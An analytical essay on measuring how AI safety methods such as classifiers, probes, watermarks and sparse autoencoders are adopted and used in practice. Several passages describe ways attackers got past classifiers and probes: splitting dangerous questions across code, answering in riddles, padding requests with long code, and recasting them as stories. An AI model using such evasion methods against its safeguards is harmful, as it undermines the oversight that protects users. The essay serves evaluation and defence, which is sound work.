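Denominators need as much care for AI safety methods as they do in clinics. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether AI models could recognise dangerous biological sequences. Three of Anthropic's models refused to assess 0%, 38% and 7% of the harmless ones. There were also refusals on dangerous sequences, and the share of dangers detected changed about tenfold depending on whether the evaluator left refusals out or counted them as detections. Penetration is similarly ambiguous. As *Exstill* (2026) explains, some companies run a lightweight classifier on all requests and a stronger one only on those the first one flags. Such a company can truthfully report that it screens 100% of its traffic, although the stronger classifier runs on very little of it.

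Measuring fidelity by counting settings can miss an important change. If engineers keep nine of ten published settings but change the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request, fidelity is 90%, but the classifier may stop far fewer harmful requests. Running the published and modified versions on the same test set and reporting both results helps show the effect of the change.

Even within one publication, the version that people attacked may not be the one that is practical to use. Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack a prototype, and in an estimated 3,000 hours or more nobody found a method that reliably got around it. But that prototype refused many more requests than later versions did. The low figures for refusals and computing come from an improved version, which they tested with automated attacks, so it would be a mistake to quote the attackers' failure and the 0.38%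 as results for the same system.

The same tests produced a clear case of implementation failure. The researchers traced one participant's apparent success against the classifiers to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had already detected the harm.

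### An invented classifier: from 95% to 34%

Suppose a new classifier stops 95% of harmful requests on a benchmark. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Five companies offer suitable chat products, and the two that adopt the classifier handle 60% of all traffic. They apply it to 80% of their requests, leaving out voice calls, for example, where customers would notice a delay. They also choose a looser setting because the published one refused too many harmless requests. At this setting, the classifier stops 70% of the harmful requests it screens.

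| Stage | Share that reaches this stage | Harmful requests, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a company that adopted the classifier | 60% | 6,000 |
| Screened by the classifier | 80% of those | 4,800 |
| Stopped | 70% of those | 3,360 |

The classifier therefore stops about 34% of harmful requests (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70), and 6,640 get past it. If every company had used the published version on all its traffic, and it had performed as well as it did on the benchmark, 500 would have gotten past.

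The three factors also show that wider adoption would help most. If the other three companies adopted the classifier in the same way, it would stop 56% of harmful requests. If the two adopters instead returned to the published setting, it would stop 46%, and if they instead screened all their traffic, it would stop 42%. If researchers instead raised the benchmark score from 95% to 99%, and the looser setting improved in proportion, it would stop 35%. A researcher who sees only benchmark results would probably work on raising the score, although that would help least.

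A looser setting can still be the right choice. Suppose the published setting refuses 1% of harmless requests and the looser one 0.1%. If the adopters screen 10 million harmless requests a day, the published setting wrongly refuses 100,000 and the looser one 10,000. If the classifier's developers had insisted on the published setting, one adopter might have dropped the method. If that company had half of the adopters' traffic, the classifier would stop only 23% of harmful requests (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.95) despite perfect fidelity, which is less than it stops with the looser setting.

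The 34% depends on some generous assumptions. Harmful requests must be spread across companies and products in the same way as other requests, and the 70% must hold for real requests as well as test cases. The calculation also counts every harmful request the classifier stops as a harmful answer prevented, although the model might have refused some of them anyway. If the models already refuse half of all harmful requests, and the classifier stops the same share of the remainder, it prevents 1,680 harmful answers instead of 3,360.

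The figure also describes requests rather than people. A person who tries three wordings on a screened product has about a 66% chance of getting at least one past a classifier that stops 70% of requests, if the attempts are independent. Someone who needs answers to ten separate questions, and can ask each only once, has almost no chance of getting all ten. But the attempts may not be independent. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards for most questions in a field. A person with one of those might get all ten answers despite a classifier that stops nearly everyone else. For dangers that need many steps, counting completed harmful projects may be more useful than counting requests.

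### How AI developers differ from clinics

In the invented clinics, a rise in adoption from 55% to 80% meant that 25 clinicians had changed their behaviour. Adoption is a much coarser measure with five AI companies, because each company's decision moves it by 20 percentage points. Each decision can also affect millions of users. Counting companies can also mislead. In the example, two of the five companies adopted the classifier, which is 40% adoption, but they carry 60% of the traffic. If the other three had adopted it instead, adoption would have been 60% but would have covered only 40% of the traffic. Reports should therefore give both the share of companies and the share of traffic.

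With so few adopters, an average opinion is also less informative, because one executive can switch off a classifier that fifty engineers like. Researchers also can't learn much by randomly assigning five companies to different implementation strategies, though a company can randomly assign its own users or requests to different settings.

Some methods have fewer levels to measure. *Innovating Technology-Enhanced Interventions for Youth Suicide* points out that fully automated programmes have nothing to measure at the provider level, because no therapist comes between the young person and the software. A classifier that blocks requests automatically is similar. A monitor that sends warnings to human reviewers is more like Infer, because it depends on many people who can each ignore it. The most useful single figure for such a monitor is probably the share of warnings that reviewers act on.

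Another difference is that the adopter is often also the developer and the evaluator. Anthropic built the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues describe, tested them, and measured the extra refusals on its own traffic. The company therefore has complete records and can fix faults quickly. Calcagno and colleagues thought that having a team of analysis specialists inside Facebook helped tremendously in getting programmers to respond. But a method's success at the company that invented it is weak evidence that it would be feasible elsewhere, where nobody knows the method as well. Outsiders may also have no way to check the figures, as with Ontario's surgical checklists.

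The cost of implementing a method is also harder to separate from the cost of developing it. Hermes and colleagues note that the two stages can blur together for a technology. A company that trains a classifier for its own product might count the expense as research, which would make the method look cheaper to introduce than it would be for a company starting from nothing.

AI models also change faster than treatments. A clinic may use the same nine questions for years, but an AI company may replace both the model and the classifier within months. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which appeared about a year after the original paper, compares four successive designs. It measures refusals in each design's first week of use, which is too early to show whether anyone kept it. If a company replaces a classifier with a better one, the original hasn't lasted, but the company still screens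 requests. It makes sense to report separately how long a version lasted and whether the company kept that kind of screening.

Hermes and colleagues recommend recording at least when each update happened and what it changed, and relating this to changes in use and results. For a safety method, the record should include changes to the underlying model. An unchanged classifier may perform worse on a new model that phrases its answers differently, and to someone who didn't know the model had changed, the classifier could seem to have stopped working for no reason.

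The analogy is weakest for people who intend harm. If nine of ten clinics introduce a depression questionnaire, depression doesn't move to the tenth. But someone whose request a classifier blocks can try another company, or a product the first company left unscreened. In the invented example, suppose half of the 3,360 blocked requests succeed on an unscreened product. Protection falls from 34% to about 17%. If all of them succeed there, it falls to zero, although the classifier still screens 48% of all traffic and the companies still record 3,360 blocked requests.

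Average coverage can understate protection too. If only the two adopters' models are capable enough to give dangerous answers, the traffic of the other three companies hardly matters. The classifier then stops 56% of the requests that could lead to harm (0.80 × 0.70), as long as nobody moves to the adopters' unscreened products. Those products are then the most serious gap, because they may run the same capable models. Evaluators should therefore break coverage down by what each model can do as well as by traffic.

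The 70% in the example could also shrink over time, even if the companies changed nothing, because people who mean harm learn. Sharma and colleagues expected attackers to develop more sophisticated methods, so they made flexibility one of their design requirements. Bacteria can similarly become resistant to an antibiotic even when doctors prescribe it correctly.

Measuring whether people move is hard because a company can't see its competitors' records and may not count harmful requests on products it doesn't screen. But it could run the classifier silently on its own unscreened products, in a shadow mode like the one the Nairobi clinics used. A rise in harmful requests on those products soon after screening began elsewhere would suggest that people had moved there.

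## What is known about the use of AI safety methods in practice?

The invented classifier's overall protection depended on adoption, coverage and performance at the chosen setting. Public sources don't give all three figures for any of the real methods below, but they allow a rough sorting. Some methods work in tests and run in real products. Others work in tests, but companies that could use them don't. A few proved weak when people tried them. For the rest, the public evidence is too thin to tell whether anyone uses them or whether they help.

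### Screening that runs on real traffic

Anthropic gives the clearest statement of coverage, on a help page for two of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Classifiers check every user request to these models and all other input, such as files and web search results, so penetration for user requests is 100%. But a classifier can check every request and still miss most of the dangerous ones, so coverage is informative only alongside test results.

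*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the most detailed test results, though Opus 5 may run a later version of the system it describes. In Anthropic's 2025 system, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer without the request. Attackers got past both by scattering pieces of a dangerous question through a computer program, or by having the model answer in riddles that made sense only alongside the request. Anthropic's researchers therefore had a classifier read the request and answer together, then looked for ways to reduce the computation this required.

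People were invited to attack each design. In the table below, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
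| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A *probe* is a very small classifier that reuses numbers the model has already computed while reading and answering, so it takes almost no extra compute to run. In the last design, the probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier.

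The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older design's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. If the older design adds 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, as the 2025 system did, the newest design adds about 0.8%. This is consistent with the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's summary.

Most of the fall in refusals must have come from something other than the redesign, perhaps a different threshold. Anthropic's researchers compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the older design in the table already refused only 0.073%. The final design also refused slightly more than the one before it.

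Finding one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is little evidence that the newest design is harder to break than the oldest. If the two were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, attackers would still have about a one in seven chance of finding so few weaknesses. Experts working outside the reward scheme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

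Anthropic's view of feasibility changed within a year. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented the extra computing and refusals as low enough for a real product. The 2026 paper, with several of the same authors, describes much the same figures as having limited the system's viability. The older system hadn't changed, but one that needed less computing now existed. Feasibility has no agreed cut-off here or in the feasibility questionnaire for clinicians.

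The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began on 1 December 2025 and was similar to the shadow mode in the Nairobi clinics. The figure is a good forecast of refusals, because the requests were real, but it can't show how users react to being refused.

### Who gets refused

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused. If one request in 2,000 comes from a biologist, and a classifier blocks all of those requests and no others, its refusal rate is only 0.05% even though no biologist can use the product.

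Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5, another of Anthropic's 2026 models. The company wrote in August 2026 that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and knew they would frustrate biologists, but it considered misuse potentially catastrophic. The block also let it release the model to everyone else. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which reduced the effect.

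According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The test questions contain far more biology and cybersecurity than ordinary traffic, so these rates are consistent with a low average refusal rate. They are a better guide than that average to how often a researcher in those fields would have met refusals.

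The switch to another model also made the tests harder to interpret. In Agents' Last Exam, the switch appeared in a separate log but not in the response, so an evaluator who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with answers from Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

Refusals can cost users money. Under Anthropic's billing rules for Fable 5, users pay for a request that the biology classifier blocks before the model has produced any output, but not for one that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that point. Anthropic says it charges for the biology requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and because biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. A biologist whose harmless question the classifier blocks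 therefore pays a small part of the implementation cost, which is missed if only the extra computing is counted.

Stronger screening can be less acceptable. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An evaluator who measured only the safeguards' strength would have missed the added interruptions for programmers.

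### Probes that had to read long prompts

Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests revealed a failure that an easier benchmark would have missed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, such as an attack request buried in the code of several software projects. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they instructed to act as a classifier.

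| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which weights some words more | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that looks for the most suspicious short stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a few dangerous lines among hundreds of thousands of harmless words barely change the result. The third averages over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which a long harmless text can't dilute. In tests on short prompts alone, the first probe looks only somewhat worse than the third. A company that relied on such tests could have deployed a probe that anyone could defeat by pasting in enough code.

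Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues preferred to change the probe's design, a decision about feasibility as much as accuracy.

They also accounted for acceptability when they chose the threshold. Because attacks are rare and ordinary requests are common, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity only two-fifths as heavily as a missed attack. In effect, they judged that a security student can tolerate more interruptions than someone fixing a web page.

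The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When the language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Neither the probe nor the language model was reliable against people who adapt. When another model rewrote the attack requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

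Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This shows that one company has adopted probes. The test results can't show what share of Gemini's conversations the probes screen, how closely the deployed probes match the tested ones, or how often they interrupt harmless work.

### A text watermark that OpenAI held back

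A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise the text later. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had one but hadn't released it. According to The Decoder's (2024) summary of the story, the company had discussed the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about one. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, put the watermark's reported effectiveness at up to 99.9%.

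OpenAI's own statement, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, was more cautious. The company called the method highly accurate, even when someone paraphrased parts of the text, but less robust when someone translated or reworded all of it, which a student who wanted to cheat could quickly learn to do.

The company also had evidence on acceptability. Willison (2024) quotes the Journal on a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. According to Digital Trends, however, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that such a tool would be unreliable and probably lead to false accusations of cheating, and 30% said they would drop the chatbot. The Decoder, apparently describing the same group, reports only that a detector would put off nearly a third of users. A company deciding whether to release the watermark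 would want to know whether these users would leave or would only be put off.

The two results are compatible, because the people in the second survey would have had their own text watermarked. Both are also forecasts, since no user had yet tried the watermark. People who threaten to leave a product often stay, particularly if competing products also watermark text.

The 69% of users who feared false accusations doubted the detector's accuracy, and OpenAI could have tried to change their minds by publishing its error rates. Publishing them wouldn't help with users who simply didn't want anyone to know they had used ChatGPT. The published percentages don't separate these two groups, although each group calls for a different implementation strategy.

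According to the reports, as of August 2024 OpenAI had chosen not to release its watermark. One source told the Journal that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". But the watermark's weakness against translation was a technical reason to hesitate, so the delay cannot be attributed entirely to concern about user reaction.

### Image marks that don't reach the next company

Images allow a more direct check, because anyone can generate one and look for a mark. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) did this for 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one of "A PhD student" and one obvious fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they ran the available detection tools on the files and read the companies' documentation.

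They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 generators (38%). Five of those marked only some of their images, so 14 (28%) did so consistently. The average conceals a large difference between companies that run their own models and companies that build on someone else's:

| Type of generator | Generators with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 8 of 10 |
| Company builds on another's model and names it | 6 of 15 |
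| Model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 2 of 10 |
| Company uses a model under its own brand without naming it | 3 of 15 |

Most of the generators in the lower rows used models from two developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, both of which build invisible watermarks into some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find the watermark in many of these generators. The method had reached its developers' own products but disappeared when other companies used the models. The developers could probably reduce this loss more easily than anyone else by building the watermark into image generation itself, so that other companies would have to remove it deliberately.

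The quality of the marks varied too. Twelve generators recorded the image's origin in its metadata, which is text stored in the image file, and six of those used no other mark. Only eight generators put an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Social media sites often strip metadata from uploaded pictures, so a generator that relies on metadata can mark every image it makes, yet few of the images people see in their feeds will carry the mark.

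Visible labels were even rarer, with nine generators (18%) adding one. Five of those let users remove the label, in some cases by paying for a subscription, so only four (8%) always labelled their images. A company that sells the removal of a label has a reason to make the label annoying, so a label on the free version is weak evidence that the company is committed to transparency.

The 38% is the share of generators that mark their images. The share of AI images that carry a mark could be much higher or lower, because the survey counts ChatGPT the same as a little-known phone app. Large companies marked their images more often, so the share of images with a mark may well exceed 38%. The 38% itself could be too low, because Rijsbosch and colleagues may have missed marks that no public tool can detect. It could also be too high, because they counted a generator as marking its images if its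 documentation said so, even without a detectable mark.

The survey of 50 image generators predates the European Union's legal duty to mark AI-generated images, which the 2024 AI Act set for August 2026, so its figures are best read as a baseline. Repeating the survey with the same products would show whether a law is an effective implementation strategy, though only three of the 40 generators from outside Hugging Face had a provider in an EU country.

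### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

The *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, is the clearest case of a method that people tried and found weak. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites this activity as a short list of active features. Many researchers worked on the technique, hoping that each feature would match an idea people can recognise, such as a request for something illegal.

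In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that weren't in the training examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 of unfamiliar kinds.

An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly. A classifier that used a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

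This could have been an implementation failure. The team's autoencoders had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts and not on a chat model's replies, so they might have lacked the right features. Smith and colleagues checked by training new autoencoders on chats and adjusting existing ones. Adjusting them helped, but closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse than one trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding information that the task needed.

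These checks, which the Ontario checklist study lacked, make it much harder for a supporter of the method to argue that the researchers merely used it badly, at least for this task.

The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, however. Features from the autoencoders had revealed irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and the team removed these before the test. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and failed on new examples. Finding such differences was the one job the autoencoders did well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could achieve similar results even on this job, though they didn't rule out other uses for autoencoders.

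A later test suggests that the weakness is not limited to one task. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from the artificial data.

Smith and colleagues decided to give the technique lower priority because of their own results and those of several other teams. They still expected it to be useful for exploring puzzling failures, but suspected that the field had invested too much in it. Researchers had enthusiastically adopted the technique before anyone had shown that it beat a simpler one. Infer had the opposite problem at Facebook, where it was useful but went unused until its developers changed how programmers received its reports.

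The linear probe's near-perfect score in one domain didn't carry over to every setting either. In later tests by Kramár and colleagues, the averaging linear probe missed 70% of attack requests disguised with known jailbreaks and nearly all long attack requests. The two teams used different models and looked for different kinds of harm, so the results don't conflict.

In January 2023, OpenAI released a tool that tried to recognise AI-written text without a watermark. Information Age reports that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays, the tool would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven that students wrote themselves. OpenAI withdrew it after six months. That is a very short time for a product to be available, but withdrawing it was right because the tool had failed, so low sustainability isn't always a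 sign that implementation went wrong.

### Tools with little evidence of use or effect

*Responsible-AI tools*, such as checklists, workshop guides, documentation templates and software for measuring bias, are meant to help developers notice and fix ethical problems in their systems. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examines how people evaluate these tools. It covers 27 tools of different kinds, chosen from a list of 243 that came mostly from academic publications. Thirty-seven publications discussed the 27 tools.

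In most of the evaluations, researchers studied *usability*, or how easily people could work with the tool, typically by watching a few people try it or running a workshop. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool brings about the intended change. The tools were chosen for variety, so four in 37 isn't an estimate for the whole field, and the search ended in 2022. But health researchers also tend to study opinions more than effects.

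Usability is close to feasibility and is worth knowing about, but many of these tools aim to interrupt developers' habits. A checklist that changes nothing will do very well if evaluators ask whether it fits into the existing workflow. One of the publications recognised this conflict in comparing an automated tool with an interactive one. It noted that automation saved time but might leave users with less understanding, because they explored less.

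Many evaluations also observed one person working alone. A developer may find it easy to fill in a template describing her training data during a one-hour study, but her manager may not give her an hour to do it at work. Use of the template depends on whether it is feasible for her team, which the study did not measure.

Evidence of adoption was indirect, since direct measures such as monthly users weren't public. Berman and colleagues instead looked for signs:

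| Sign of use | Tools, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| More than 20 academic citations | 13 |
| More than 40 copies of the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software | 8 |
| Built into a larger platform | 8 |
| Adopted in industry | 8 |
| No evidence of use found | 7 |

Some tools showed several signs of use, so the rows add up to more than 27. Citations are the most common sign but also the weakest, because researchers can cite a tool without opening it. Copies of the code are weak evidence too, because people can copy code without using it. Berman and colleagues had tried to pick widely adopted tools, which makes the seven with no evidence of use more notable.

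### Which outcomes have figures

The outcomes that people have measured differ a good deal from one method to the next:

| Method | Outcomes with public figures | What those figures leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | Wrong refusals (acceptability), extra computing (cost), share of requests screened on two models (penetration) | Whether the live version matches the published one (fidelity), and how long each version lasts (sustainability) |
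| Google DeepMind's probes | Computing cost, and false alarms in tests | Penetration, fidelity, and false alarms in live use |
| OpenAI's text watermark | Users' opinions before any release (acceptability) | Whether users would have left, and what running the watermark would cost |
| Marks on AI images | Share of products with a mark (adoption) | Share of images with a mark (penetration), and whether products keep it |
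| Sparse autoencoders | None, as the tests concerned effectiveness | Costs, and how many teams still use them |
| OpenAI's 2023 text detector | Time until withdrawal (sustainability) | How many people relied on it |
| Responsible-AI tools | Usability (feasibility), and indirect signs of adoption | Fidelity, cost, penetration and sustainability |

Outsiders could obtain some of these figures without a company's help. Marks and refusals both appear in a product's output, so Rijsbosch and colleagues only needed to generate images, and Vals AI only needed to ask questions. Penetration, such as the share of conversations a product screens, is harder to observe. Someone who sends harmless requests can't tell whether a product screens every conversation or half of them, and sending harmful requests reveals only what the product blocks. The public therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose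 about penetration and cost.

Companies also choose which failures to disclose. Smith and colleagues published their negative results as informal notes because they didn't think the results suited a paper. Studies of patient-safety practices rarely reported failures, and AI companies have even less reason to announce that they built a safeguard and then dropped it. The short list of methods known to be weak probably omits many that other teams tried but never wrote about.

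## Should AI safety papers report implementation outcomes beside benchmark results?

AI researchers rarely publish usage figures. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (AI Disclosures Project, 2025) examined 9,439 papers from five leading AI companies and six American research institutions. Fewer than 5% of the companies' papers studied what happens once a system has real users. The sample covered generative AI as a whole, so the share could differ for papers on safety methods. A paper on a new technique may also have no users to describe. Still, readers who want to know how much a method protects people often have only its benchmark score.

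### The nearest proposals

There seems to be no published proposal that AI safety papers report the eight outcomes beside their benchmark results. The nearest is a rubric for grading *safety frameworks*, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks from their models at an acceptable level. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, each with grades from A to F:

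| Question for the graders | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders check both of these? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The rubric therefore separates a framework that wouldn't work from one that the company won't follow, much as Proctor's working group did for treatments. Graders judge feasibility by whether the necessary technology exists and whether the company has the skills and money to use it. They judge compliance by whether there is a clearly responsible person, incentives for staff to keep the commitments, and someone who monitors whether they keep them. Empowerment covers the resources those staff have and their protection from interference, for example by the product team.

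The adherence grades are forecasts about a whole framework, so they can't replace figures on a single method. A company could get an A for compliance because it has appointed an overseer and set up good incentives, and then screen only half its traffic. One of the rubric's 21 indicators covers whether third parties audit how the company carries out its framework, but none measures how much a method is used.

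*Bringing implementation science to AI*, by the research organisation IDinsight, comes closer to the eight outcomes, but it concerns AI tools in health, education and other development programmes. It starts from an existing scheme for testing the model, then the product, then users' behaviour, and finally the effect on people's lives. IDinsight wants evaluators to check appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity and sustainability before they pay for the final test. In one example, a midwife uses an AI tool to identify high-risk pregnancies. She may use it correctly and refer the right women, but they won't benefit if the hospital has no room for them.

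Other researchers have examined the gap between AI research and practice without asking for such reports. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) surveyed 73 researchers in the Netherlands who work on machine learning and public health. They rarely used formal methods to find or reduce unfairness in their models, and about 70% had little or no training in the subject. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) criticise benchmarks for providing little evidence of whether people take up AI tools, work around them or ignore them. They plan to have large panels of people try commercial systems on realistic tasks. These panels could show how people react when a chatbot refuses a request, but not what share of the chatbot's traffic the company screens.

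Health research offers a more direct precedent. Rudd, Davis and Beidas (2020), in *Integrating implementation science in clinical research to maximize public health impact*, asked researchers who test treatments to also report implementation strategies and outcomes. The StaRI guideline for implementation studies already existed, but researchers testing treatments didn't report their strategies systematically, so Rudd and colleagues proposed changing the guidelines those researchers already used. The same approach would probably suit AI safety, where a few extra lines in the documents that companies publish with each model may get more use than a new guideline.

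### Reasons to report them

Suppose a monitor checks each command from a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, before the command runs. It holds suspicious commands until a human reviewer approves or rejects them. In its developers' tests, it holds 90% of harmful commands and 0.1% of harmless ones.

If a company installs the monitor and its agents still do damage, figures on use would help researchers choose between improving the monitor and improving its delivery. The figures might show, for example, that the monitor reads only 60% of the company's commands, or that reviewers approve many held commands without opening them.

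Reporting early how much staff time a method needs would help too. If the company's agents run 10 million commands a month and nearly all are harmless, the monitor will hold about 10,000 of them by mistake. At two minutes each, reviewing them will take 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. A company with ten times as many commands would need about twenty people. Including this calculation in the original paper might lead the researchers to reduce false alarms before trying to catch more attacks.

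People may also count an unused method as protection. OpenAI's text watermark, for example, helped no teacher or editor while the company held it back. A government official who reads only about a method's accuracy may ease other precautions too soon.

These reasons apply mainly to use, delivery and cost. The case for requiring opinion scores is much weaker, because researchers don't yet have good evidence that favourable opinions predict use.

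### Objections and replies

Outside researchers usually can't see how companies use their methods. A university team may not know which companies run its monitor or how many commands the monitor checks. But the team can report the outcomes it expects, such as the extra computing and the number of false alarms, and companies can report the actual outcomes. The paper should label the team's figures as forecasts, because real commands may differ from test cases.

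People can like a method without using it, so papers should report opinions and use separately. Health researchers don't always do this. *Six practical recommendations for improved implementation outcomes reporting* (Lengnick-Hall, Gerke and colleagues, 2022) describes one study that combined acceptability, feasibility and appropriateness into a variable called "value", and another that set out to study adoption but assessed barriers to adoption instead.

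Rewarding easy adoption could also favour weak methods. A filter that looks for forbidden words costs almost nothing and is easy to install. But as Schwartz and Waters point out, a filter that reacts to "self-harm" treats a public health campaign like a message from someone in crisis. If paper reviewers added a score for ease of use to the score for protection, such a filter could score higher than the monitor.

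Reviewers can avoid this by keeping the two scores separate. Alaga and colleagues likewise argue that a single overall score for a safety framework would lose important nuances. Lengnick-Hall and colleagues want researchers to keep implementation outcomes separate unless they have a strong theory or evidence for merging them. Researchers can still multiply the share of commands that the monitor reads by the share of harmful ones it catches, if they also report both numbers.

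Separate figures won't remove the pressure completely, since a reviewer may still prefer the cheaper method. That would be a mistake with early research, because costs can fall quickly, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers. Researchers should be able to report "not yet measured" for a new method without losing credit.

Companies have a stronger reason for keeping some figures private. Competitors could learn from detailed costs, and attackers could use coverage figures to find products without a monitor. Publishing ranges would reduce both risks, but a range such as "over 90% of commands" covers both 91% and 99.9%, although the first leaves ninety times as many commands unread. Companies would do better to publish a range for the *unread* share, such as below 0.1%, 0.1 to 1%, 1 to 10%, or above 10%. They could also give exact figures to an auditor in confidence, though the public would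 then have to trust the auditor.

Acceptability matters less where a law requires a method, because a company has to install it whether or not its engineers approve. Fidelity and penetration may then matter more, since a company can comply on paper and change very little. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation for fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some of the others may have been implemented without leaving a public record, but citizens can't tell which. Acceptability still matters under a mandate, because reviewers who resent a compulsory monitor may approve commands without reading them, much as surgical teams in Ontario may have ticked boxes without doing the checks.

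### A report in eight lines

The extra reporting could be short. Lengnick-Hall and colleagues based their advice on a review of 358 studies, during which trained readers needed extra help with about 8% of the articles, mostly because these gave too little detail about the outcomes. They recommend that researchers:

- define each outcome and use the same term for it throughout
- state its role in the analysis, such as a possible cause of better results or an effect of training
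- name the referent, the thing that the outcome describes
- report who supplied the data and what kind of data they are
- report when and how often anyone measured the outcome
- distinguish the unit observed from the unit that the conclusion is about, such as an engineer and her company

The other source for a short report is the *Standards for Reporting Implementation Studies (StaRI) Statement* (Pinnock, Barwick and colleagues, 2017), which lists 27 items. Ten of them have separate entries for the implementation strategy and the intervention. Researchers should always complete the strategy entries, but for the intervention they may cite strong existing evidence that it works instead of testing it again. Pinnock and colleagues wrote the checklist for health research but thought it might be useful in other fields, and they expected some answers to be "not applicable".

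Here is how the company might complete a report on the invented monitor six months after launch:

| Line | Intervention: the monitor | Implementation strategy: the launch programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | A small language model reads commands and holds suspicious ones for a reviewer | Monitor on by default in new projects, one hour of training for reviewers, weekly feedback to them |
| 2. Evidence of effect | Published version held 450 of 500 harmful test commands (90%) | None, as every team got the programme |
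| 3. Adoption | 150 of 200 teams have used it at least once | 36 of 40 reviewers attended the training |
| 4. Penetration | Read 6 million of 10 million commands in month six | No reviewer got feedback in month six |
| 5. Fidelity | Engineers removed a slow second check, and the live version holds 85% on the same test; reviewers opened 8,400 of 12,000 held commands in month six | Managers sent feedback in 10 of 26 weeks |
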